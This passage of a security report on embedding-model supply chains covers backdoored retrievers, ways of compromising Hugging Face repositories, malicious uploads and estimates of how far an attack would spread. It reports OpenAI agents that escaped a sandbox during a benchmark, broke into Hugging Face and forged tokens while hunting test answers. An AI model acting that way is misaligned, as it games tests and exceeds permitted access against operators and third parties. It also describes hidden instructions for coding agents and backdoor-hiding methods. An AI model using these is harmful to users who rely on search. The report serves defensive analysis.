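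*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports much better results for a move from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to all-mpnet-base-v2, with the best adapter recovering 98 to 99% of the new model's results. However, Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model would have ranked it in the top ten, whereas Zhao and colleagues used human judgements of relevance. Queries without an adapter also recovered 59 to 72%, which is hard to explain because the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions and a direct comparison should fail. Zhao and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to what a company would experience.

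An attacker who swapped in unrelated weights wouldn't supply an adapter, so search would get even worse. Users would complain, and some operators would trace the problem to the model. Maintainers can also break search with a legitimate update. If Sentence Transformers put better but incompatible weights into the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 repository, every unpinned system with an existing index could break at its next restart. Maintainers can avoid this by publishing the new model under a new name.

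#### Moving to new weights gradually

An operator who wants the new weights must eventually re-encode every document, but can spread out the work. In one method that Zhao and colleagues tested, the old model and index retrieve candidates for each query. The new model then ranks those candidates, first encoding any it hasn't already encoded. The documents that people search for therefore move to the new model first.

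The cost is fairly easy to estimate. If the collection has $N$ documents and each query has $K$ candidates, a document has on average a $K/N$ chance of being a candidate for any one query. If every document had exactly that chance, the share that the new model had encoded after $m$ queries would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^m$$

For a million passages, 50 candidates and about 7,000 queries, the formula gives 29.5%. The actual share was lower, between 25.4 and 26.5%, because some passages were candidates for many queries. Zhao and colleagues proved that the formula never underestimates the expected share. In the move from MiniLM to BGE, recall was within 0.0023 of the new model's when only 26.4% of the passages had new vectors.

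This method works only if the operator still has the old weights. An operator who loads the newest version from "main" without tracking revisions may not realise there are two models to manage.

#### What the old index means for an attacker

An altered model will go unnoticed in a system with an existing index only if it leaves the vectors of ordinary queries almost unchanged and moves only a few chosen ones. Its vectors for new documents must also be compatible with the old ones. The requirement is much looser if the victim builds a new index with the altered model, because the model can then change every vector as long as the similarities between texts stay about the same. A new project that downloads the altered model is therefore an easier target than an existing one that updates to it.

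An old index isn't a reliable safeguard, though. Researchers have found ways to change how a model handles queries without re-encoding the documents. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) describes training that changes only how queries are encoded, while the document vectors stay fixed. *DEPT* (2026) describes a tuning method that keeps document vectors close to the stored ones, so the tuned model can still search the old index. Neither paper is about attacks, but both suggest that a model can behave differently and still be compatible with old vectors.

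### What does a backdoored embedding model do to search results?

In published tests, backdoored embedding models worked almost as well as the originals except when a trigger appeared, which made search fail or return passages chosen by the attacker. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested altered versions of E5 and of Contriever, a retrieval model from Meta. The models supplied passages to a language model that could search several times before answering a question. In the main test, the trigger was the ordinary word "author", and the backdoor promoted an existing article about Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question.

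When the trigger was present, every search returned the article among its top three results for at least 99.8% of the questions. The table shows the effect on the answers, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer matches the correct one. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents.

| Model and question set | Original model | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, trigger |
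|---|---|---|---|
| E5, HotpotQA | 59.4 | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 56.9 | 56.6 | 26.5 |
| E5, TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| Contriever, TriviaQA | 72.0 | 71.5 | 46.3 |

Without the trigger, the altered models lost between 0.3 and 2.4 points, so an operator who ran a quality test before installing one would probably have accepted it. Even without the trigger, the altered models returned the cathedral article for about 2 to 3% of questions, compared with none for the original models. A user might find that odd but could easily mistake it for a normal search error.

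With the trigger, the language model made about one extra search per question, but this didn't make up for the bad results, and its answers were still much worse.

Xu and colleagues also built backdoors that push useful passages out of the results without promoting any particular document. These lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points when the trigger was present. The attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger. On 90 normal questions that already contained the word "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original models.

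Specific questions can also trigger a backdoor. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B so that each of 100 chosen questions would return five passages supporting a false answer. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the average number of these five passages in the top five results rose from 1.87 to 4.84 for Qwen and from 2.41 to 4.89 for BGE-M3.

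The attack hardly affected other questions. In every test of the final method, the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by at most 0.021, or about one passage for every 50 questions. After Liu and colleagues trained the altered Qwen model further on harmless data, as a developer might when making a derivative, between 81.5 and 94.3% of the attack's effect remained.

### Does the attacker also need text in the victim's collection?

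An attacker can hide useful passages or promote a document already in the victim's collection just by altering the model, as Xu and colleagues showed without changing the collection. To make the system give a particular false answer, the attacker also needs a passage in the collection that supports it. One may already be there, for example if the collection includes web pages, but otherwise someone has to add it.

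Liu and colleagues' results can be used to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. The researchers inserted the false passages into three collections and had Mistral-7B, a language model, write answers from the search results. The table shows how often Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | No false passages | False passages, original model | False passages, altered model |
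|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7% | 94% | 96% |
| Natural Questions | 3% | 73% | 98% |
| MS MARCO | 3% | 47% | 93% |

On HotpotQA, the altered model barely raised the attack's success rate, because the original already ranked the false passages near the top. An attacker who can write to a collection like HotpotQA has little reason to tamper with the embedding model. On MS MARCO, where the false passages had stronger competition, the altered model nearly doubled the success rate.

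An earlier study relied on inserted text from the start. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave a retrieval model a backdoor triggered by grammatical mistakes in a query. They marked 10,000 of the 21 million passages in a Wikipedia collection (0.048%) as the attacker's. When queries contained mistakes, the top five results included at least one of these passages for 9 to 52% of queries, depending on the question set. With correct grammar, the figure never exceeded 1.5%, and the model found the right passage about as often as the original model did.

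These success rates would probably be lower for an attack through a popular repository. In all three studies, the victim encoded the whole collection with the altered model, so none tested an index built with the original model. The researchers also had access to the collection, or one much like it, when they prepared the attack. Someone who altered a model on the Hub would reach many private collections without knowing their contents. A backdoor that promotes the Pavia Cathedral article wouldn't work on a company's collection of repair manuals, which doesn't contain that article.

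Collections that outsiders can write to are more exposed. A customer-support system may index incoming emails, and a web search tool indexes pages that anyone can publish. An attacker could send the same passage to many such systems and rely on the altered model to retrieve it.

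## How could a popular model be tampered with, and has it happened?

Nobody seems to have publicly reported a malicious change to a popular embedding model on the Hub. An attacker would need write access to the model's repository, and researchers have shown several ways to get it, including through leaked access tokens, abandoned account names and automated services. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The malicious uploads that researchers found in 2026 were all new repositories. Most imitated well-known models, and they had far fewer downloads than the popular embedding models.

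### Leaked write tokens

Programs upload files to the Hub using an access token, which works like a password. Developers sometimes accidentally leave tokens in public code, and anyone who finds one with write permission can change the owner's repositories. In December 2023, the security company Lasso Security reported finding 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens on GitHub and the Hub. Of these, 655 had write permission, including 77 for organisations' accounts. Among those organisations were the ones behind the text generators Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia. Many of the organisations revoked their tokens the same day.

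Hub users' access tokens still leak. On 10 July 2026, an AI agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the Hub and confirmed that they gave write access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion. In May, agents doing unrelated work for OpenAI had found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. Nothing suggests that any of these credentials belonged to the publisher of a popular embedding model, but such a publisher's token could give access to several popular models at once.

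An attacker with write access to a model can sometimes also run code on the computers that load it, even if the model's file format seems safe. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in the Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code during an ordinary load with `trust_remote_code` off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

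An attacker able to edit the configuration of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 could therefore have run code on any machine that had one of these versions and fetched the newest files. Machines that nobody has upgraded are presumably still vulnerable.

### Abandoned account names

If a model's owner deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). The team registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still listed, then uploaded models containing their own code. When the team deployed these models from the catalogues, the code gave them access to the environments running the models. Google then began checking its catalogue daily for models whose owners had disappeared.

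The demonstration didn't involve a popular embedding model. The accounts that publish all-MiniLM-L6-v2, BGE and Qwen3-Embedding are in use, so nobody else can register their names. Converted copies are more exposed because individual developers publish many of them. For example, Chroma's JavaScript package loads the newest version of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 from the Xenova account. If the owner deleted that account and the Hub released the name, whoever registered it next could choose what new Chroma users download.

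Old references are common. Many of the parent names that Stalnaker and colleagues couldn't match to a model are probably typing errors or deleted models, but some may include account names that anyone could now register.

### Automated conversion services

Hugging Face has offered a service that converts models from pickle to the safer safetensors format. A bot then sends the converted weights to the model's repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The service had to open a pickle file to convert it, and opening one can run code. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed in *Silent Sabotage* (2024) that a malicious file could take over the conversion and steal the bot's token. An attacker could then have sent altered weights to any repository on the Hub in the bot's name.

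The owner would still have had to accept the change, but that is a weak safeguard when the change is a file of millions of numbers. Owners also had good reason to trust the bot. HiddenLayer's work was a demonstration, and there seems to be no known attack on a popular embedding model by this route. Public accounts don't make clear exactly how Hugging Face has changed the service since.

### The July 2026 intrusion

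The intrusion into Hugging Face also began with an automated service that opened untrusted files, in this case datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. When it disclosed its role on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents in an environment without direct internet access, but from 8 July they got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and searched for them there.

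On 11 July, the agents published datasets on the Hub that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software. This let them run their own commands on the company's servers, where they collected credentials for other internal systems. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of servers that run programs together). Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

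Most of what the agents reached was not directly connected to the files that users download, but some of it could have led to those files. The table's first two columns come from OpenAI's report, and the third is an inference from them.

| What the agents obtained | What they did with it | Could it have affected a public model? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' credentials with write access | Shared them with other agents | Yes, any model those users could edit |
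| Control of 41 dataset-processing workers | Collected credentials and internal data | Not directly |
| Administrator-level access to clusters | Copied secrets and started a process with control of its host machine | Possibly, depending on what else the clusters could reach |
| Signing keys for access tokens | Forged a token and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account | Possibly, if a forged token could also write |
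| Access to Hugging Face's source code | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to one | Indirectly, if the change had reached released software |

The last row matters because someone who altered the huggingface_hub library could interfere with every model that users download through it, including pinned ones. The agents modified a private source repository, and their draft change triggered an automated test that ran their code. Someone then closed the draft and deleted the branch, so the change never reached a release.

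### What does Hugging Face's finding cover?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that people host on the Hub). It also says the company verified that its container images and published packages were clean. This second statement is stronger because it reports the result of a check, while the first reports only that the company found no sign of tampering and doesn't explain how it looked. The disclosure came three days after the intrusion ended and four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

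Hugging Face published a more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an independent summary, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. It found that the agents had obtained write permissions, but that no unauthorised commit, container image or package had shipped through its software supply chain. It also found no sign that they had written to a database from any of the servers it examined. The summary notes that these findings don't show the agents were unable to make changes.

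The agents used public datasets on the Hub to send commands to the servers they controlled and to store stolen files. Hugging Face's finding about public models presumably means only that the agents didn't alter anything other people rely on. The finding doesn't cover private models, so it gives no assurance to a company that keeps its own fine-tuned embedding model on the Hub.

Other people could also have used what the agents stole. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examines two repositories where the agents left tools and stolen data over eight and a half hours, and where anyone who found the files at the time could have copied them. The 510 files that HiddenLayer retrieved included platform tokens, a cloud credential that was still valid for hours, and a database password with no expiry date. Hugging Face says it revoked the affected credentials, but a stranger could have used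 one before then, and findings about the agents' actions wouldn't necessarily cover that. HiddenLayer also found signs of a change to a container image but couldn't determine its purpose, and it couldn't read many of the files because the agents had encrypted them.

Still, Hugging Face's conclusion about public models is probably right. The agents wanted the answers to a test, and changing an embedding model wouldn't have helped them. An ordinary change to a popular model would also be easy to see, because it creates a new revision in the public history and gives the altered file a new fingerprint. An intruder who controlled the Hub's storage might be able to avoid leaving a revision, but anyone with a copy from before July could still compare its fingerprint with that of a fresh download. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the main embedding models, though each would take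 only minutes.

### Lookalikes and other malicious uploads

Publishing a new repository takes no special access, and all the known attackers in 2026 used this method. Their most downloaded upload imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attacker copied the original's documentation almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository became the Hub's top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

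HiddenLayer believes the repository's like and download counts were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The downloads would also have been easy to fake, because the Hub counts requests, and 244,000 in 18 hours is fewer than four a second. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

From September 2026, another attacker published fake versions of small Qwen2 test models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 such repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads. One of them, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 of the downloads and contained no model. If the user allowed the repository's code to run, it installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker,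 and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker earned about $5,000. Its researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. The campaign targeted operators of GPU servers that run models with Xinference or GPUStack. Xinference also serves embedding models such as GTE, so some of the targets may well run retrieval systems.

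On 24 November, the security company JFrog found a Hugging Face account whose fake Llama model stole credentials from any machine that ran its code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run by the agent published its keys and a database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

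#### What the scan of 3.27 million repositories found

Two days later, a security researcher scanned the whole Hub. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that 5 of the Hub's 3,273,389 public model repositories contained malicious files in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, but Düzgün warns that fewer users may have been affected.

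Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, contained a Windows remote-control program hidden after the end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the program did nothing at first. On 26 November the attacker changed the models' chat templates, the instructions that format each conversation, so that the models would begin their replies with a command to unpack the program. A user then had to copy and run the command. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained hidden instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

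ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's two models and notes that copies from before 26 November lack the instruction to show the command. The download count is from 27 November, and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) says that Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November. So many of the people who downloaded them probably got a file that was harmless unless they fetched it again. The attacker waited for people to adopt the model and then changed it, and someone with access to a popular repository could do the same.

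By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one malicious file was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

Five repositories in 3.27 million isn't the rate of malicious models on the Hub. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, according to Faisal, so the rate among those is about 1 in 45,000. Düzgün's method checks for poisoned chat templates and data hidden after the weights, but not for backdoors in the weights themselves. The scan also couldn't include repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as JFrog's 13.

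Both tricks also need a model that writes text. An embedding model only outputs numbers, so it can't show a user a command or give instructions to a coding agent.

#### How do these uploads compare with a popular model?

In July 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, an average of about 99 a second. The table shows how long the model takes to match the downloads of each group of malicious uploads. It includes one more case, from March. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), listed as *Reverse Shell Malware*, describes a fake Qwen2 model that gave its author remote control of the user's machine.

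| Malicious uploads in 2026 | Repositories | Downloads | Time all-MiniLM-L6-v2 takes to get as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reverse Shell Malware*, March | 1 | 108 | 1 second |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | 1 | about 244,000, mostly faked | 41 minutes |
| Fake Qwen2 test models, September and October | 31 | more than 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| Mir2k and timdedid, November | 5 | 2,428 | 25 seconds |

The comparison overstates the difference in the number of victims, because many requests for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 come from programs that already have the files, whereas someone who downloads an unfamiliar repository usually doesn't have it yet. But even if only one request in a thousand came from a new user, the model would gain about 8,500 new users a day, more than three times the total downloads of the five GGUF repositories.

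None of the malicious models named in these reports imitated an embedding model. That may be because text generators attract more attention and their users are more likely to own the powerful GPUs that cryptocurrency mining needs. Attackers also use the Hub without publishing models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Spaces that promoted fake computer game cheats.

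### What do the Hub's scanners look for?

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with its own tools and other companies' scanners, checking for known malware, file formats that can run code, and suspicious instructions in pickle files. These checks probably stop many crude attacks, but several known malicious uploads got past them.

PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* reports that in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models with malicious pickle files, which the Hub's scanner had missed because their author had compressed them in an unusual way. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 had been online for three days when researchers found it, and every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Antipov reports that the scanners from JFrog and Protect AI also missed the cryptocurrency miner in qwen2-tiny, because they didn't detect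 what its Python code would do. The second model in JFrog's November case, which had no weights and so no pickle file to scan, also triggered no warning.

In each of these cases the upload contained harmful code, which a better scanner could have found. A scanner of this kind cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. If the backdoored E5 from Xu and colleagues' study were saved in safetensors, its tables would have the same names and dimensions as the original's, with somewhat different numbers that would match no signature of known malware. A clean scan of an embedding model therefore means that loading it is probably safe, but it provides almost no information about how the model will rank passages.

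To find a backdoor, someone has to run the model and observe what it does, and how hard that is depends on the trigger. A tester could add each of all-MiniLM-L6-v2's 30,522 word pieces to 1,000 ordinary queries and check whether any word piece moves all the queries toward the same point. That would take about 30.5 million encodings, or 11 hours on an ordinary processor at the 750 queries a second that Sentence Transformers reports for a similar model. This test might well find a trigger like "author", which Xu and colleagues used.

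If the trigger were a pair of word pieces, there would be about 932 million combinations, and the same test would take 39 years. A GPU would shorten that to less than two years, and a large company could divide the work among many GPUs. But triggers can take other forms. Long and colleagues used grammatical mistakes, and Liu and colleagues used 100 specific questions. A tester who didn't already suspect such a trigger would have little chance of finding it.

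Comparing a model with a trusted copy is much easier, because any difference in the weights produces a different fingerprint. But the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was in the first release, since no clean copy exists. It also doesn't help with a new fine-tune, whose weights are supposed to differ from its parent's.

### Has anyone found a backdoored embedding model in use?

No confirmed case seems to be public. The backdoored versions of E5, Contriever, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding described in the previous section all come from research papers. The known malicious uploads used code or hidden instructions.

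This is only weak evidence that no such model exists. Routine scans can't detect one, hardly anyone seems to run the more demanding tests on published embedding models, and victims would have trouble noticing one.

A better reason to think that such backdoors are rare is that most of the known attackers wanted money or credentials, which malicious code can deliver within seconds on any machine that runs it. A backdoor in an embedding model changes only which passages a search returns, which is much harder to turn into money. It would be more useful to someone who wanted to influence what people read or target a particular organisation. Such an attacker would also have more reason to stay hidden, so the cases researchers have caught may not be typical of those they have missed.

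## How far would one compromised upload spread?

Nobody has reported a malicious change to a popular embedding model, so how far one would spread can only be estimated. If someone altered all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for a day, between about 7,500 and 7.5 million deployments would load the altered files. The range is wide because public data don't show how many deployments make the model's 255.4 million monthly requests. The harm would also depend on what the attacker changed. Malicious code can steal passwords from any machine that runs it, while a backdoor in the weights would probably do nothing in most of the systems that load it.

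### A formula for reach

The reach of a compromised upload is the number of deployments that load the altered files, either from the repository itself or through a derivative. As a formula, it is

$$R=N\,m\,a+\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,N_i$$

The term $N\,m\,a$ is the direct reach:

- $N$ is the number of deployments that name the checkpoint.
- $m$ is the share of them that follow "main", and so load the newest version.
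- $a$ is the share of those that load the files afresh before someone removes the change.

The sum covers the $k$ derivatives whose makers copied the altered files before the removal:

- $N_i$ is the number of deployments that load derivative $i$.
- $s_i$ is the chance that the backdoor survives in derivative $i$. It is 1 for an exact copy and usually lower for a fine-tune.

Suppose 1,000 deployments name a model, 80% of them follow "main", and a quarter of those restart while the altered files are up. The altered files would directly reach 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 200 deployments. Suppose someone also fine-tunes the altered model in that time, and 50 other deployments use the result. If the backdoor has a 90% chance of surviving fine-tuning, this adds 50 × 0.9 = 45 deployments on average, for a total of 245.

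### The estimate for all-MiniLM-L6-v2

Friedman found 255.4 million requests in 30 days, which is about 8.5 million a day, or 355,000 an hour. If $D$ is the daily number and each live deployment makes $c$ counted requests a day, the number of live deployments is $N=D/c$. Assuming $c$ is between 1 and 1,000, $N$ is between 8,500 and 8.5 million.

The share $a$ also depends on $c$, because a deployment that starts often is more likely to start while the altered files are up. Assume that a deployment makes one request each time it starts and that its starts are evenly spaced. Its chance of starting within a window of $w$ days is then $cw$, up to a maximum of 1, and the direct reach is

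$$N\,m\,a=\frac{D}{c}\cdot m\cdot\min(1,\,cw)=m\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{D}{c},\;Dw\right)$$

Here $D/c$ is the number of deployments and $Dw$ is the number of requests during the window. The direct reach is $m$ times the smaller of the two, so an attack can't reach more deployments than there are requests while it lasts.

The table assumes that 88% of deployments follow "main" because Yasmin and colleagues found that about 12% of open-source projects name a model version. The middle column assumes 20 requests a day, which is the average ratio of the Hub's public count to the deduplicated count from Longpre and colleagues.

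| Time until removal | 1 request a day (8.5 million deployments) | 20 requests a day (426,000) | 1,000 requests a day (8,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 312,000 | 312,000 | 7,500 |
| 2.5 hours | 780,000 | 375,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 day | 7.5 million | 375,000 | 7,500 |

If each deployment makes one request a day, removing the compromised upload after an hour instead of a day lowers the reach from 7.5 million to 312,000. Faster removal makes no difference in the right-hand column, where every deployment makes a request about every minute and a half. But the figures in that column may be too high for short attacks. The online shop from the section on downloads makes its 1,000 requests all at once at night, so an hour-long attack in the afternoon would miss it.

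Pinning lowers the direct reach in proportion to the share of deployments that pin a version. Assuming one request per deployment, a one-day attack would directly reach 7.5 million deployments if 88% follow "main", 4.3 million if half do and 850,000 if only 10% do. The true share could be higher or lower than 88%. It may be higher among the programs behind the download count, because a program pinned to a full commit hash makes no requests once it has saved the files. It may be lower because some projects that name no version load a copy of their own.

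Deployments differ enormously in how often they contact the Hub. Suppose that 99% of requests come from deployments that make 1,000 a day, and the other 1% from deployments that make one. There are then about 8,400 heavy users and 85,000 light ones, so light users make up 91% of deployments. An attack would reach about 10,500 deployments in an hour and 82,000 in a day. Light users can therefore add more to the total than heavy ones, even though they generate little of the traffic.

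The upper end of the range, 8.5 million separate deployments of one small model, seems unlikely. Hugging Face has about 18 million users, so that would be almost one deployment for every two users, although people can also download models without an account. Tens or hundreds of thousands is more believable, but only the Hub's request logs could narrow the estimate.

#### What derivatives add

Derivatives would add little to the spread during a short attack. In mid-2025, no retrieval model had more than about 4,000 recorded direct derivatives, or about 5,800 if a third are unrecorded. If a family of 5,800 grows by 1.4% a week, the average for derivatives on the Hub, people make about 82 new derivatives in a week and about one in a 2.5-hour period.

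If ten deployments use each derivative and a backdoor has a 90% chance of surviving, a 2.5-hour attack would reach about 11 more deployments and a week-long attack about 740. If the altered weights stay up for six months, the number rises to about 19,000, which is more than twice the direct reach in the right-hand column of the table but only 5% of that in the middle column.

### Does the formula work for software packages?

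Software packages offer a way to test the formula, because package archives keep detailed logs and attackers have altered several popular packages. LiteLLM is a Python library that connects programs to many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two versions of it on PyPI containing code that stole passwords and access keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute.

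At that rate, there would have been about 258,000 installs during the attack. The remaining input is $m$, the share that takes the newest version. *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by the AI research company FutureSearch, examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. (The match with the figure for models is a coincidence.) With $m$ = 0.88, the formula predicts 0.88 × 258,000 ≈ 227,000 malicious downloads, almost twice the actual number.

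The actual number implies that $m$ was about 46%. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned, but it calculated this from the same download counts, so its estimate doesn't independently confirm the 46%. FutureSearch's data suggest why 88% was too high. Many teams use lock files, which record the exact version of every package when the file was last updated, and a lock file protects a team even if the package's own version rule is loose. The 88% also gives a package with ten users the same weight as one with ten thousand.

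If 88% is too high for embedding models by the same factor, the figures in the table above fall by almost half. But the correction for models is probably smaller, because an ordinary Python lock file lists packages, not models from the Hub. A team that has fixed every package version can still load whatever is on "main" when its program starts.

The window in which a compromised upload was available is hard to determine, even with server logs. FutureSearch's analysis, published a day after the LiteLLM attack, gave a window of 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's later report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned anyone who had installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 without pinning the version, a window of more than five hours. Investigators of an attack on a model would miss some victims if they used too short a window.

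#### Reach without a time limit

An older measure ignores time. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, studied npm, the main public archive of JavaScript packages. They defined a package's reach as the set of other packages that depend on it, directly or through a chain of dependencies. In 2018, the average package reached about 230 others. The top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20 to 25% of all packages on npm.

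This measure is an upper bound on the spread among packages because it assumes that every package takes the newest version and nobody removes the malicious one. It works fairly well for npm because a program that installs a package also installs everything the package depends on. But most derivatives of a model don't load the parent again, so counting all the descendants of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would exaggerate the spread of a new attack. Counting the packages that load the model when they run would be a closer equivalent, but nobody seems to have done this across programming languages.

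Zimmermann and colleagues also looked at two packages that attackers had taken over. One, event-stream, reached 5,466 other packages, and 1,165 packages on npm reached at least as many. The other, eslint-scope, reached more than 100,000, counting its use in developers' tools, but 347 packages still ranked higher. Attackers took the packages they could get into, which weren't the most influential ones. If the same is true of embedding models, an estimate for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is close to a worst case, and a model such as bge-large-en-v1.5, with a twentieth of the requests, may be just as likely a target.

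### Four kinds of attack compared

The next table applies the method to four kinds of attack, and every reach figure in it depends on assumed inputs. The figures for the popular repository use the 426,000 deployments and 88% from the estimate above, with removal after 2.5 hours for malicious code and six months for a backdoor. The tampered framework copy is assumed to gain 2,000 new deployments a day and stay up for 30 days, and the lookalike to gain 100 a day and stay up for 13 days.

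| Attack | Speed | Likely time to discovery | Reach in this example | What remains after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the popular repository | 355,000 requests an hour | Hours | 375,000 load the files, and the code runs on 37,500 | Stolen passwords, installed malware, container images |
| Backdoor in the popular repository's weights | 355,000 requests an hour | Months, unless someone investigates the change | 394,000 | Saved copies, vectors in indexes, derivatives |
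| Tampered copy from one framework | Mostly new installations | Weeks or months | 60,000 | Saved copies, vectors in indexes |
| Lookalike upload | Starts with no users | Hours to weeks | 1,300 | Users' own copies, and stolen passwords if it contained code |

#### Malicious code in the popular repository

Malicious code would spread quickly but would probably not last long. When an attacker altered the JavaScript package axios on 31 March 2026, the security company Sophos saw the first activity on its customers' machines 24 minutes after publication and a widespread effect after 39 minutes. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog, estimates that the whole attack lasted about three hours. Axios has about 100 million downloads a week, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives about 60 million requests a week, or about 230,000 in 39 minutes.

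Many deployments would load the altered files without running the attacker's code, which would need outdated software or a flaw like the one Pluto Security disclosed in June. The table assumes 10% of deployments are vulnerable. A newly discovered flaw could raise that share to nearly 100%, at least until the library's developers fixed it.

The formula also leaves out one way malicious code can spread further. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects access keys from developers' machines and attackers use those keys to alter more packages. LiteLLM was compromised this way after its key leaked through Trivy, a security tool that attackers had already compromised. Code in a popular model could likewise collect Hub tokens with write access and use them to alter other models, though altered weights in a safe format can't do this.

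#### A backdoor in its weights

Deployments would load backdoored weights just as quickly, but the backdoor could remain unnoticed for much longer. The altered file would appear in the repository's public history, and new weights in a model from 2021 ought to look odd to anyone who checked. But proving that the file is malicious would be much harder than noticing it, and people could well believe an attacker who described the change as a routine conversion.

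Attackers can also make backdoors harder to detect. After building their backdoors, Xu and colleagues added a second, weaker one and then trained the model to unlearn it. This disturbed the patterns that detection tools rely on but left the original backdoor working. One tool's score for separating queries with a trigger from ordinary ones fell from 46.5 to 29.3, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 50 (perfect). The tool still worked to some extent, and backdoors that always promote the same document were harder to hide.

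#### A tampered copy from one framework

Most frameworks save the model after the first download, so a tampered copy mainly affects new installations and containers that start with an empty disk. The assumed 2,000 new deployments a day would be plausible for a popular framework, but there don't seem to be public figures on how many users keep the default model.

A compromised file on a company's own storage could take longer to discover than one on the Hub, even though it affects fewer systems. It has no public history, and the Hub's scanners don't check it. If the file is a converted copy, comparing its fingerprint with the original's can't show whether someone tampered with it, because conversion also changes the fingerprint.

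#### A lookalike upload

A lookalike starts with no users and has to attract them. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter model within a day, perhaps because it was at the top of the Hub's trending list. HiddenLayer then found nearly the same malicious script in six more repositories, which had been uploaded from another account 13 days earlier.

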